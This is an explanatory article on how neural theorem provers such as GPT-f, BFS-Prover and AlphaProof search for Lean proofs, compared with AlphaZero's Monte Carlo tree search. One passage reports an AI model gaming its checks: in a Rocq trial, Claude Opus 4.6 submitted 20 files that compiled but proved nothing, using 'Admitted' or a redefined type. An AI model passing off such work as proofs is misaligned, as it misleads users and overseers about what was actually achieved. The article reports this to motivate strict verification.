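# Tree search in neural theorem provers and how it compares with AlphaZero-style planning

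## What does a machine search through when it looks for a formal proof?

A neural theorem prover is a program that uses a trained neural network to find mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. In several of the best-known provers, the network proposes next steps and a search algorithm selects which of them to follow up. These include GPT-f (OpenAI, 2020), HyperTree Proof Search (Meta, 2022) and AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof's designers modeled it on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, which also combines a network with search. A prover searches through proof states and tactics, which behave rather differently from the positions and moves that a chess program searches through.

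### Goals, tactics and the kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs as code and checking them mechanically. Most of the provers discussed here work in Lean. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are two other proof assistants. In Lean, a finished proof is a data structure called a proof term, which encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. The kernel, a small trusted part of Lean, accepts or rejects that term.

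People rarely write proof terms by hand. They type tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. Each tactic changes the proof state, which consists of the statements still to be proved, called goals, and the hypotheses available for each. When a tactic replaces a goal with new ones, those are called subgoals of the original. Once no goals remain, the term is complete and the kernel can check it.

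Here is a small theorem in full. If P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold (∧ stands for "and", → for "implies"):

```lean
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The proof starts with one goal, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P. The tactic `intro h` assumes P ∧ Q as hypothesis h, leaving the goal Q ∧ P. Then `constructor` splits this goal into two subgoals, Q and P, with h still available in each. The second half of h is a proof of Q, so `exact h.right` closes the first subgoal, and `exact h.left` closes the other. The resulting term is a function that takes any proof of P ∧ Q and returns a proof of Q ∧ P.

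That is the proof as a textbook would print it. A prover has to find it, and at every state it could have typed something else. Take the state after `intro h`, where the goal is Q ∧ P, and four things it might try there:

- `exact h` fails. The hypothesis is P ∧ Q, the goal is Q ∧ P, and Lean returns an error because the two don't match.
- `revert h` is legal and useless. As the official textbook chapter, Lean's *Tactics*, explains, `revert` is a kind of inverse of `intro`; here it moves h back into the goal, and the prover stands where it began.
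- `simp [h]` calls Lean's simplifier with h as a hint and finishes the proof at once.
- `constructor` produces the two subgoals Q and P.

The last two both lead to a proof, and the prover needs only one of them. The state is an OR node because solving any one child solves it. The subgoals P and Q under `constructor` form an AND node, which the prover solves only by solving every child.

The two subgoals in this example are independent, so a prover can work on them in either order or at the same time. Subgoals can also depend on each other. In *LeanTree*, Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025) give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which yields the subgoals 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 with m still undecided. Choosing m in one subgoal fixes its value in the other, and their software keeps such goals together in one node.

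### Why the kernel's verdict can serve as a reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, needs a score for each trial. The rules of chess supply one, but proofs in ordinary language have no comparable score. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on AlphaProof, describes the usual substitutes as comparing final answers with known solutions, or comparing reasoning steps with reference proofs using systems that are not fully trustworthy. Formal proofs don't need these substitutes because Lean's kernel checks them. AlphaProof attempts millions of statements, trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, and discards the failed attempts. It also assigns a reward of −1 to every tactic, which favours short proofs.

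A search that runs out of time gives no measure of how close it came to finding a proof, and its failure doesn't show that the statement is false.

It also matters that the verdict comes from the kernel rather than a looser check. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal with only a warning, and Rocq has a counterpart, `Admitted`. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, attempted 244 theorems with only the Rocq compiler as a tool. It proved 198 of them. Of the 46 failures, 20 were files that compiled without error but proved nothing. Fourteen of these used `Admitted`, and six redefined a type to get around the theorem statement. A training run that rewarded compiling would have rewarded those 20 too, about one in eleven of its apparent successes.

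Step-by-step interfaces have also accepted incorrect proofs. Kripner and colleagues' prover found 12 that the Lean REPL accepted. The REPL, which lets other software run Lean one command at a time, originally did not pass tactic results to the kernel. The remedy is a strict final check. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) counts a problem as solved only if the file builds cleanly, the theorem statement is unchanged, and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. AlphaProof's final check also runs the complete file through Lean and inspects the axioms.

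### Why blind search fails

Chess has a finite list of legal moves in each position, but a theorem prover has no such list of tactics to go through. A tactic is a string of text that can include arguments, such as the name of a lemma, a number, or an algebraic expression.

A search can be limited to a fixed list of tactics. The baseline in *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) had no learned component and tried the same 17 tactics on every state, in a fixed order of priority. Of 244 test problems, it solved 23 when it could expand one state, 41 with four, 44 with eight and still 44 with 128. Caps on depth and on the number of waiting states may explain part of that plateau, but one of the paper's examples suggests that the list was also a limit. The task is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. Lean's `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, can do this in one step if it receives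 the right facts as arguments, including that (a − b)² is never negative. (Expanding the square gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2.) The baseline had `nlinarith` on its list but failed because it had no way to generate the argument, while GPT-f generated it and proved the theorem.

The prover therefore needs free text, which makes the choice of tactics unbounded again. Exhaustive search is impractical even with a modest sample of tactics. If each state has only eight tactics worth following, there are 8¹⁰ paths ten tactics deep, just over a billion, and each further step multiplies the count by eight. For this reason, *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) rules out plain breadth-first search for deep proofs.

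A policy limits the width of the tree. It is the network output that proposes tactics for a proof state, each with a probability. After `intro h` in the example, a good policy would give `constructor` and `simp [h]` most of the probability and would seldom propose `revert h`. The search then tries only a handful of likely tactics. This is risky because, as Lample and colleagues point out, if every tactic sampled at a goal fails, the prover has no information about where to sample next.

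A value function estimates how promising a state is, which matters because Lean reports illegal tactics but not hopeless ones. In an example from the Lean textbook, the tactic `generalize 3 = x` turns the trivial goal 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5, where x is arbitrary. Lean accepts the tactic, but the new goal can't be proved, and a prover without a value function could use its whole search budget beneath that state. In HyperTree Proof Search, the value represents the probability of proving the goal, while AlphaProof's network estimates the number of tactics left, expressed as a negative number.

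In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, learned guidance raised the number of test problems solved from the baseline's 44 to about 60, or 24.6%. GPT-f had the same limit of 128 expansions as the baseline, sampled 16 tactics at each, and ran one search per problem. The proofs it found averaged 2.5 tactics, so searches were not yet very deep.

### One tactic at a time, or the whole proof at once

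Everything so far applies to a step-level prover, which generates one tactic, receives the new proof state, and generates the next. A whole-proof prover writes all the tactics at once and has Lean check the result. Kripner and colleagues call the first kind "white-box" and the second "black-box".

On the example theorem, a whole-proof prover would write every line from `intro h` through `exact h.left` without being shown that `constructor` had left Q and P open, in that order, so it has to infer the intermediate states. If it swaps the last two lines, the attempt fails, even though half of the tree was right. But it needs no special machinery, because proving becomes a text-to-text task, and any improvement in language models carries over directly. Kripner and colleagues observed in 2025 that whole-proof methods had gained from this while step-level tree search had improved little. They attributed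 tree search's slow progress mainly to poor tools and data. In a small experiment they call preliminary, a pretrained model did better when it received the intermediate proof state.

Newer agents take an approach somewhere in between, writing whole files, reading the errors and trying again. The Rocq trial suggests that they too benefit from seeing the proof state. In 15 of Opus 4.6's 46 failures, the proof had open subgoals that the model could not detect from the compiler's output, so the experimenters built a tool for inspecting goals step by step.

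### The benchmarks and how to read their scores

Three collections of formal problems come up again and again.

miniF2F, which Zheng and colleagues published, has 488 problems at high-school level, divided equally into a validation set and a test set of 244. The name alludes to the IMO Grand Challenge, but only 20 of the 244 test problems come from the IMO. Another 60 come from the American competitions AMC and AIME, and 130 from MATH, a dataset of exercises graded from easy to hard.

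*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark, with 640 formalised problems from the Putnam, the North American mathematics competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved one of them in Lean, with ten attempts at each problem. The benchmark has since grown to 672 problems. In August 2026, the company Logical Intelligence claimed in *Aleph prover* that its system of that name had solved all of them, at an average cost of about $74 per problem.

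AlphaProof's team built formal-imo from 258 past IMO problems. They left out geometry because Lean's mathematical library lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems. AlphaProof solved 33.2% of formal-imo with two minutes per problem on one Google TPU chip, and 58.3% with its largest budget, 500 TPU-days per problem.

Many results take the form pass@k, the share of problems that a prover solves in at least one of k independent attempts. This measure is easy to misread because what counts as an attempt differs between provers. For a whole-proof prover, an attempt is one written proof. For a prover that searches, as Tsoukalas and colleagues specify, an attempt is an entire search, with any number of calls to the network. GPT-f's pass@8 on miniF2F therefore allowed up to 8 × 128 × 16 = 16,384 sampled tactics, while a whole-proof prover's pass@8 allows eight written proofs.

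Repeated attempts also help less than one might expect. GPT-f solved 24.6% of the problems at pass@1. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 90% of them within eight tries. It actually solved 29.2%, because it could solve some problems nearly every time but never solved most of them.

Budgets differ in units as well as in size. The PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), lists some budgets in dollars and others in days of GPU time, attempts, or tool calls. Aleph Prover has three entries on it, with 500 problems solved at a limit of $100 per problem, 637 at $400, and 668 at $1,400, so a single score for Aleph Prover would mean little without the dollar limit.

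The benchmark problems also change. The Lean part of PutnamBench had 644 problems when *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) used it and 658 soon after, and AlphaProof's published score covers a held-out set of 189. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found 16 miniF2F statements that were impossible to prove as written, and many others that were easier than the original competition problems. They corrected over 300 statements and released two new versions of the benchmark. In one of their tests, where a translation model first turned the English problem into Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 69.7% of the original test set, 63.5% of the lightly corrected one, and 55.7% of the version that restores the full competition wording.

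This makes small gaps between systems hard to interpret. AlphaProof reached 97.7% on the miniF2F test set with 12 TPU-hours per problem, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.0% for its largest model at pass@2048. But AlphaProof was tested on its team's corrected version of the problems, and Hubert and colleagues advise caution in comparing its score with other systems' results.

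## How does AlphaZero choose a move?

DeepMind presented AlphaZero in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started with the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, a champion engine, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its search is almost unchanged from that of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes that search in full.

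AlphaZero's policy and value function are two outputs of one neural network. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position in repeated passes, called simulations. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training.

### One simulation

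For each move a in a position s, the tree stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the move, n(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and Q(s,a) is the average value those simulations returned.

A simulation starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and selects the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a))

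Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy considers likely and the search has seldom visited. Take a position with three moves, c = 1.5 and N = 10:

| Move | n | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| B | 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
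| C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The search follows B next. A and B have the same bonus, because B has half of A's probability but also half of its 1 + n, so B's better average decides between them. C has the largest bonus, since no simulation has tried it, but it has no average to add. (In practice c is a little lower. In the settings that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took over from AlphaZero, it starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 simulations.)

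After B, the same rule picks the opponent's reply, and the simulation continues this way until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. AlphaZero adds the position and runs the network on it once. The policy gives P for each legal move, n and Q start at zero, and the value function estimates the result. If the game is already over, AlphaZero uses the actual result under the rules instead.

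Older versions of MCTS had no value function, so they evaluated a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game and recording who won. These random playouts, which give MCTS the "Monte Carlo" in its name, produce very noisy estimates. The first AlphaGo combined playouts with a value network, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero dropped the playouts.

The last step is backup, which passes the new value up the path. Suppose AlphaZero is White, and the simulation went through B and then a new Black reply. The network values the resulting position, with White to move, at −0.2. Each move is scored from the perspective of the player who made it, so Black's reply receives +0.2 and White's move B receives −0.2. B's average falls from 0.20 over three visits to 0.10 over four. With N now at 11, the scores are 0.47 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C, so the next simulation tries C for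 the first time.

Stockfish and similar engines pass values up the tree by minimax, which assumes the best play for each side, so a single position deep in the tree can decide the value at the root. Silver and colleagues argue that this is risky with a neural network, because one large evaluation error can reach the root, while an average over many positions tends to cancel such errors. The average still soon reflects a strong reply, because PUCT sends more and more simulations to it. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, although it examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. But the programs also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging.

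### From visit counts to a move

After its simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move using the visit counts at the root. It plays the most visited move in matches, but in training it draws a move at random in proportion to the visits, which makes the games more varied.

After the ten simulations in the table, AlphaZero would therefore play A in a match, although B has the higher average. B's average is weak evidence because it comes from only three visits, while a move can collect many visits only if its average stays high as its bonus shrinks. A longer search would reverse the choice. If the averages stayed at 0.10, 0.20 and 0 (in a real search they keep changing), PUCT would give roughly 207 of 800 simulations to A, 575 to B and 18 to C.

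### Learning from its own searches

In that longer search, the policy began with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the visits ended up at about 26%, 72% and 2%. If the values are roughly right, the second set of numbers is better than the first. AlphaZero's training consists largely of teaching the policy to produce the second set straight away:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, with a full search for every move.
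2. For each position it stores the visit proportions, π. Once the game ends, it also stores the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player who was to move.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), where v is the network's value and p(a) its probability for move a. The first term pulls the value towards the result of the game, and the second pulls the policy towards the visit proportions. (A further small term discourages large weights.)
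4. The improved network guides the searches in the next games.

The search rarely visits moves to which the policy assigns a low probability, so training could simply reinforce the policy's existing preferences. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities at the root during training. The value function is less prone to this problem because the rules, not the network, determine the game result z that it learns to predict. Chess training took nine hours and used 44 million games, which AlphaZero could generate in that time only because it had 5,000 of Google's TPU chips for the task.

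Even after all this training, the network plays much worse without search. After 40 days of training the policy to imitate the search, Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it simply played the policy's most probable move. The gap is more than 2,000 points, and a lead of 200 means a 75% chance of winning. Search made less difference on Atari video games, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that their program MuZero played well with a single simulation and stopped improving at about 100. They suspect that errors in its learned model of the games limited the benefit of more search.

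The training loop is a case of a more general method called expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* some months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. In expert iteration, a fast network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a slow but strong search (the "expert"). The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

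"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tested the parts of its method separately on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. MCTS guided by the trained policy beat plain MCTS in 97% of games, whereas plain MCTS with twice as many simulations beat the original version in only 56%. The paper also compared a network trained only on which move the search chose with one trained on the proportion of visits the search gave each move. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit proportions carry more information because they also show when two moves were almost equally good.

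Expert iteration requires a search that finds better solutions than the network finds alone, but it doesn't require an opponent or even MCTS. It therefore also suits theorem proving, where the network can imitate the proofs the search finds.

### What board games supply

AlphaZero's version of the loop relies on several things that board games provide:

- A short list of legal moves. Go has 362 at most, counting the pass. AlphaZero's chess policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the rules strike out those that are illegal in the position.
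- Exact rules. The search can work out the position after any sequence of moves without error.
- An opponent. In self-play the other side improves along with the learner, so the games get harder at about the right pace.
- One starting position, from which self-play can generate all the positions needed for training.
- A result at the end of every game. The designers had to enforce this: AlphaZero's chess and shogi games counted as draws if they ran too long, and AlphaGo Zero scored any Go game that reached 722 moves.

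Lean also supplies exact rules, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Proving has no opponent to raise the difficulty as the prover improves. As Hubert and colleagues point out in the AlphaProof paper, it also has no single starting position from which self-play could reach everything else, so somebody has to supply the theorems. Two successors of AlphaZero relaxed some of these conditions for reasons unrelated to mathematics, and provers could build on them.

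### Search without an opponent or a full list of moves

MuZero, the first of these successors, is best known for learning a model of the game instead of being given the rules. A prover doesn't need a learned model, because it can run Lean. But Schrittwieser and colleagues also extended the search to tasks with one player and with rewards along the way, which is closer to a prover's situation. In such tasks, backup adds the rewards on the path to the new state's value and never changes the sign. With a reward of −1 per tactic, as in AlphaProof, a state three tactics above a new state valued at −4 receives −7, if the proof doesn't split into subgoals.

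This creates a problem of scale because PUCT adds Q to a bonus based on a probability, and a bonus of 0.4 hardly matters next to a value of −7. MuZero therefore rescales Q so that the lowest value seen anywhere in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the values range from −30 to −2, for instance, −9 becomes 0.75.

MuZero still needs a full list of moves at every position. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement with Sampled MuZero. When the search adds a new state, it draws K actions from the policy and considers only those. Sampling works for robot joints, which can take any angle, and in principle for sentences, so it also works for tactics.

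PUCT needs a correction when actions are sampled. Suppose a prover draws eight tactics for the goal Q ∧ P from the earlier example and gets `constructor` five times, `simp [h]` twice and `revert h` once. Likely tactics already come up more often in the draw, so if PUCT also used the policy's probabilities as its prior P, it would count the same preference twice. Sampled MuZero instead sets the prior to the policy's probability for an action, divided by the probability of drawing that action and multiplied by its share of the draws. When the draws come straight from the policy, the two probabilities cancel and the prior is the share of draws, here 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Hubert and colleagues prove that the improved policy computed from the sample approaches the one for the full list as K grows. In their experiments, search was also much more robust with the corrected numbers than with the raw probabilities.

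The paper tested how much sampling weakens play in Go, where searching all 362 moves is also possible. It compared versions trained with 15, 25, 50 and 100 sampled moves. Play got stronger as the number of sampled moves rose, and 50 moves, about a seventh of the full list, came close to the full search. Each setting was trained only once, but the result isn't surprising because, as the paper notes, a search with a limited number of simulations visits only high-probability moves anyway.

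A small sample may not be enough for proofs. The top 50 moves from a good Go policy nearly always include a strong one, but a difficult theorem may need a tactic to which the policy gives a very low probability, and the search can't try a tactic that wasn't sampled. *The Mathematical Game* (Pierre, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2023) gives some idea of how many proofs a narrow search can miss. It tested a shallow search on 200 theorems using Holophrasm, a prover for the formal language Metamath. The search proved 78 theorems when it considered the two most probable steps at each goal, and 117 when it considered nine.

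One remedy, progressive widening, is to start with a small sample of actions and draw more at the states the search visits most. Hubert and colleagues mention it as a possible addition to Sampled MuZero, and AlphaProof uses a form of it.

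## How does best-first search find proofs in GPT-f and its successors?

Best-first search keeps a list of open states, scores each one, and always expands the one with the highest score. It can run with only a policy and needs no simulations or visit counts. Polu and Sutskever (2020) used it for GPT-f in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. Several later step-level provers used the same algorithm with a different score.

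### The GPT-f algorithm

Zheng and colleagues tested a Lean version of GPT-f on miniF2F, but the original worked in Metamath. Every proof step in Metamath cites an earlier theorem and states what to substitute for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, a prover can cite the rule that A = B and B = C together give A = C, with 3 + 2 for A, 4 + 1 for B and 5 for C. This leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5, so citing that definition proves it. The term 4 + 1 doesn't appear in the original goal, so the prover has to come up with it. Polu and Sutskever chose a language model because it can generate such terms.

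A Metamath goal, together with the list of earlier theorems, contains everything a prover needs to know to work on it. GPT-f can therefore handle each goal separately, and its search runs on a queue of open goals:

1. The theorem enters the queue with a score of 0.
2. GPT-f takes the goal with the highest score out of the queue and samples 32 tactics for it from the policy, a language model with 774 million parameters.
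3. It discards duplicates and applies the rest. Each valid tactic adds its subgoals to the proof tree and to the queue.
4. A new subgoal's score is its parent's score plus the logarithm of the tactic's probability.
5. GPT-f repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has proved the theorem or expanded 128 goals.

GPT-f scores each goal by the cumulative log-probability of the tactics that led to it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a tactic with probability 0.5 followed by one with probability 0.2 gives −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. GPT-f therefore always expands the goal whose whole chain of tactics is assigned the highest probability by the policy.

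Subgoals from the same tactic have the same score because the same chain of tactics led to all of them. Anything beneath them scores lower, so GPT-f expands all of these subgoals before it goes deeper into any one of them. This order suits an AND node, where every subgoal must be proved.

A single search can sample 128 × 32 = 4,096 tactics, and the standard test allowed four searches per theorem. Testing the model on about 1,000 theorems took about one GPU-hour per theorem.

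### A score learned from earlier searches

The cumulative log-probability measures how likely the policy was to reach a goal, but not whether the goal is provable. To estimate provability, Polu and Sutskever trained a value function on the searches GPT-f had already run.

Each search produces many goals, some proved and some not. In the training data, proved goals have the label "P" and unproved goals "N", and the language model learns to predict the label from the goal. Its probability for "P" is an estimate of how likely the goal is to be provable. To score a goal, GPT-f multiplies the estimates for all the subgoals that the same tactic produced. If a tactic produces one subgoal rated 0.9 and another rated 0.3, both score 0.27, because the proof needs both. This score replaces the cumulative log-probability in the queue, while the policy still proposes the tactics.

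The labels are imperfect. An "N" may belong to a provable goal that the search never got around to.

Polu and Sutskever compared two rounds of search and retraining with the value function against two rounds without it. The policy trained on the new proofs in both versions. The model solved 42.56% of the validation theorems before the first round. After the second, it solved 47.21% with the value function and 43.15% without it. The gap was narrower for a smaller model with 160 million parameters, which solved 40.70% with the value function and 38.34% without it.

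Four percentage points are about 40 theorems here. They don't isolate the value function's effect on search, because in the second round it also influenced which proofs were available to train the policy. With the value function and a larger budget of 32 searches with 256 expansions each, GPT-f solved 56.22% of the held-out test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier Metamath prover. GPT-f also found shorter proofs of known theorems, and the researchers contributed 23 of these proofs to the main Metamath library.

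### From "provable?" to "how many steps left?"

In 2021 Jesse Michael Han and colleagues adapted GPT-f to Lean, where it worked on whole proof states instead of single goals. A search over whole states doesn't combine the scores of separate subgoals, but it can't solve those subgoals separately.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, kept this arrangement but replaced the original provable-or-not value function with one that predicts the size of the remaining proof. Provable states therefore get different scores if one is closer to the end of its proof. The model assigns probabilities to eleven buckets. Bucket 0 is for states the search never proved, bucket 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 are for progressively shorter proofs. The state's value is the average bucket number, weighted by these probabilities and divided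 by 10 to give a number from 0 to 1. If the model gives a 50% chance to bucket 10, 30% to bucket 5 and 20% to bucket 0, the value is (5 + 1.5 + 0) / 10 = 0.65.

The new score made little difference to the number of theorems solved. With one search per theorem, the prover solved 56.3% of a validation set from mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, using the new score and 55.6% using the old provable-or-not score. On the miniF2F validation set, it solved 28.5% and 28.3%, respectively. Polu and colleagues also wanted the new score because it steers the search, and therefore the training data, towards short proofs.

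Polu and colleagues report that a search guided by log-probability alone solved 46.7% of the mathlib set. The search with a value function solved almost ten points more, but its model had also received more training, so the value function may not account for the whole gap. On miniF2F, the log-probability search solved 28.4%, and the value function and extra training together added 0.1 points. They conclude that a value function trained on library theorems transfers poorly to competition problems.

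"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" reports further gains from the choice of training problems. Instead of a self-play opponent, the prover was given statements of graded difficulty without proofs, including 5,600 generated inequalities and 327 exercises, mostly from textbooks. It solved six inequalities of the hardest grade when it was retrained between rounds of search, and none when it was not. The full programme raised the miniF2F test score from 25.9% to 29.6% with one search per problem. According to the paper, the models' main limitation was that they could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial reasoning steps.

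### Why long proofs score badly

Any search that ranks states by cumulative log-probability has difficulty with long proofs, because every tactic, however good, has a probability below 1 and so lowers the total. Ten correct tactics with a probability of 0.6 each have a combined probability of about 0.6%, and the search first expands every open state with a higher probability. Polu and Sutskever observed this in GPT-f, which tended to explore broadly before it went deep.

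BFS-Prover, a Lean prover from ByteDance, corrects for this by dividing the sum by a power of the path's length. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, define the score of a state L tactics from the root as

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th tactic and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and at α = 1 it is the average per tactic. Take a path A with two tactics at −0.9 each and a path B with five tactics at −0.5 each:

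| Path | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two tactics at −0.9 | −1.80 | −1.27 | −0.90 |
| B: five tactics at −0.5 | −2.50 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

The plain sum puts A first, although the policy was more confident at every step of B. With α = 0.5, B comes first. (The order changes at an α of about 0.36.)

The division also lets a state outrank its own parent, which can't happen with the plain sum. If the first tactic scores −0.9 and the second −0.1, the total is −1.0, and dividing by √2 gives −0.71, which is higher than the parent's −0.9. The search can then follow a run of high-probability tactics deep into one branch, which helps if the branch leads to a proof but wastes effort if it doesn't.

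### What BFS-Prover's result rests on

BFS-Prover uses plain best-first search, without a value function or MCTS. Xin and colleagues wanted to show that this could compete with more elaborate methods if the policy was good enough, so most of their design concerns training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 900,000 formal statements without proofs, and ran ten rounds of expert iteration. A second version, BFS-Prover-V2, added a planner for subgoals.

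Each round began by removing the easy problems. The prover tried every remaining statement with beam search, which always takes the policy's most probable tactics, in this case the top 32. The researchers dropped any statement it solved this way and kept the proof out of the training data, because the policy could evidently solve such problems already. The prover then searched for proofs of the other statements using randomly sampled tactics, and the researchers added the proofs it found to the training data.

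Xin and colleagues also used Lean's error messages to train the policy. At many states along a successful proof, the policy had also proposed tactics that Lean rejected. They paired the tactic from the proof with a rejected one from the same state, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the policy to favour the first. They used DPO in rounds that yielded few new proofs, and therefore little new data for ordinary training.

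The BFS-Prover paper, from February 2025, reports a score of 72.95% on the miniF2F test set, or 178 of the 244 problems. This figure counts a problem as solved if any run at α = 0, 0.5 or 1 solved it. With α fixed at 0.5, BFS-Prover solved 70.83%. That took up to 2,048 searches per problem, each with at most 600 expansions and two tactics per expansion, for a maximum of about 2.5 million tactics. With 64 searches per problem it solved 64.98%, so each doubling of the budget added a little over one percentage point on average.

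The preference training raised the result from 70.38% to 70.83%. That is a gain of about one problem, while the results of repeated runs varied by three to four points. However, the improvement appeared at every budget tested.

The length correction's contribution is harder to determine because the paper doesn't compare different values of α on the same budget. Pooling three settings also gives the search three times as many chances to find a proof by luck. One observation in the paper suggests that a good policy can overcome much of the bias against long proofs without the correction. Throughout training α was 0, so the search ranked states by the plain sum, but the average proof in the rounds shown still grew from 10.2 to 16.7 tactics. As a policy improves, it gives the right tactics higher probabilities, which shrinks the penalty. Ten tactics at 0.9 each multiply to 35%, compared with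 0.6% for ten at 0.6. Removing solved and easy problems will also have raised the average, because the remaining statements needed longer proofs.

*REAL-Prover* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prover aimed at university-level algebra, nonetheless adopts the formula and sets α = 0.5 to match BFS-Prover.

### Two learned guides

Other researchers kept best-first search and added a network that evaluates proof states. In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict how many tactics a proof still needs. They took training examples from successful proofs and labelled each state with the number of steps left. Most of these proofs were very short, averaging 2.5 steps, so they kept only 1% of the data from the shortest group and all of it from proofs of more than 20 steps. The model predicted the exact number in 75.8% of test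 cases when its input included the tactics used so far, and in 62.5% when it included only the current state.

The search combined this prediction, weighted 0.2, with the cumulative log-probability, weighted 0.8. This raised the share of mathlib theorems solved from 41.4% to 45.2%, a gain larger than the variation between the three runs, which was under one point. When sampling only eight candidate tactics, the guided search solved 42.9%, slightly more than log-probability alone solved with 32.

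The prediction was useful only as a supplement. At a weight of 0.5 the score was 44.5%, but it fell to 18.5% when the search used only the prediction. A likely reason is that the model was trained only on successful proofs, which contain no dead ends. For example, the tactic that turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5 for arbitrary x produces an unprovable goal that looks very much like one a single step from being proved. GPT-f's value function had at least been trained on some unproved goals.

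*InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a critic, a separate network for judging states, on pairs of states. Comparisons are easier to supply than exact scores because the training data only has to establish which of two states is better. With 256 searches per problem, best-first search by log-probability solved 59.4% of the miniF2F test set. When the critic guided half of those searches, the share rose to 65.9%, about 16 more problems. The average proof also grew from 1.66 to 4.44 tactics.

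The plain search in this comparison already ranked states by average log-likelihood rather than by the sum, so the critic's gain is unlikely to come from correcting for length. Part of the gain may come from mixing two kinds of search. They fail on different problems, so a mixture can beat 256 searches of one kind even if neither kind is better. Another part may come from the extra computing time the critic uses. Xin and colleagues estimate that a critic doubles the number of network calls, since the prover has to judge each state as well as propose tactics for it. Guidance can also mislead a search, and *MPS-Prover* (2025) lists biased search guidance as a common weakness of existing step-level provers.

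### What best-first search lacks beside MCTS

All these systems score a state when it enters the queue and do not update that score based on later search results. Best-first search has no counterpart to AlphaZero's visit counts, exploration bonus or backup.

BFS-Prover's correction helps with long proofs, but it can also keep the search in a dead end for longer. Suppose a theorem allows two first tactics, X and Y, to which the policy assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and only Y leads to a proof. X leads to a long chain of states that never reaches a proof, and each state has one legal tactic with a probability of 0.95. With GPT-f's original score, the search would expand 35 states on X's side before trying Y, because it takes that many for the chain's probability to fall below 0.1. With BFS-Prover's correction at α = 0.5, it would expand nearly 2,000, more than three times the limit of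 600 expansions. At α = 1, it would never try Y.

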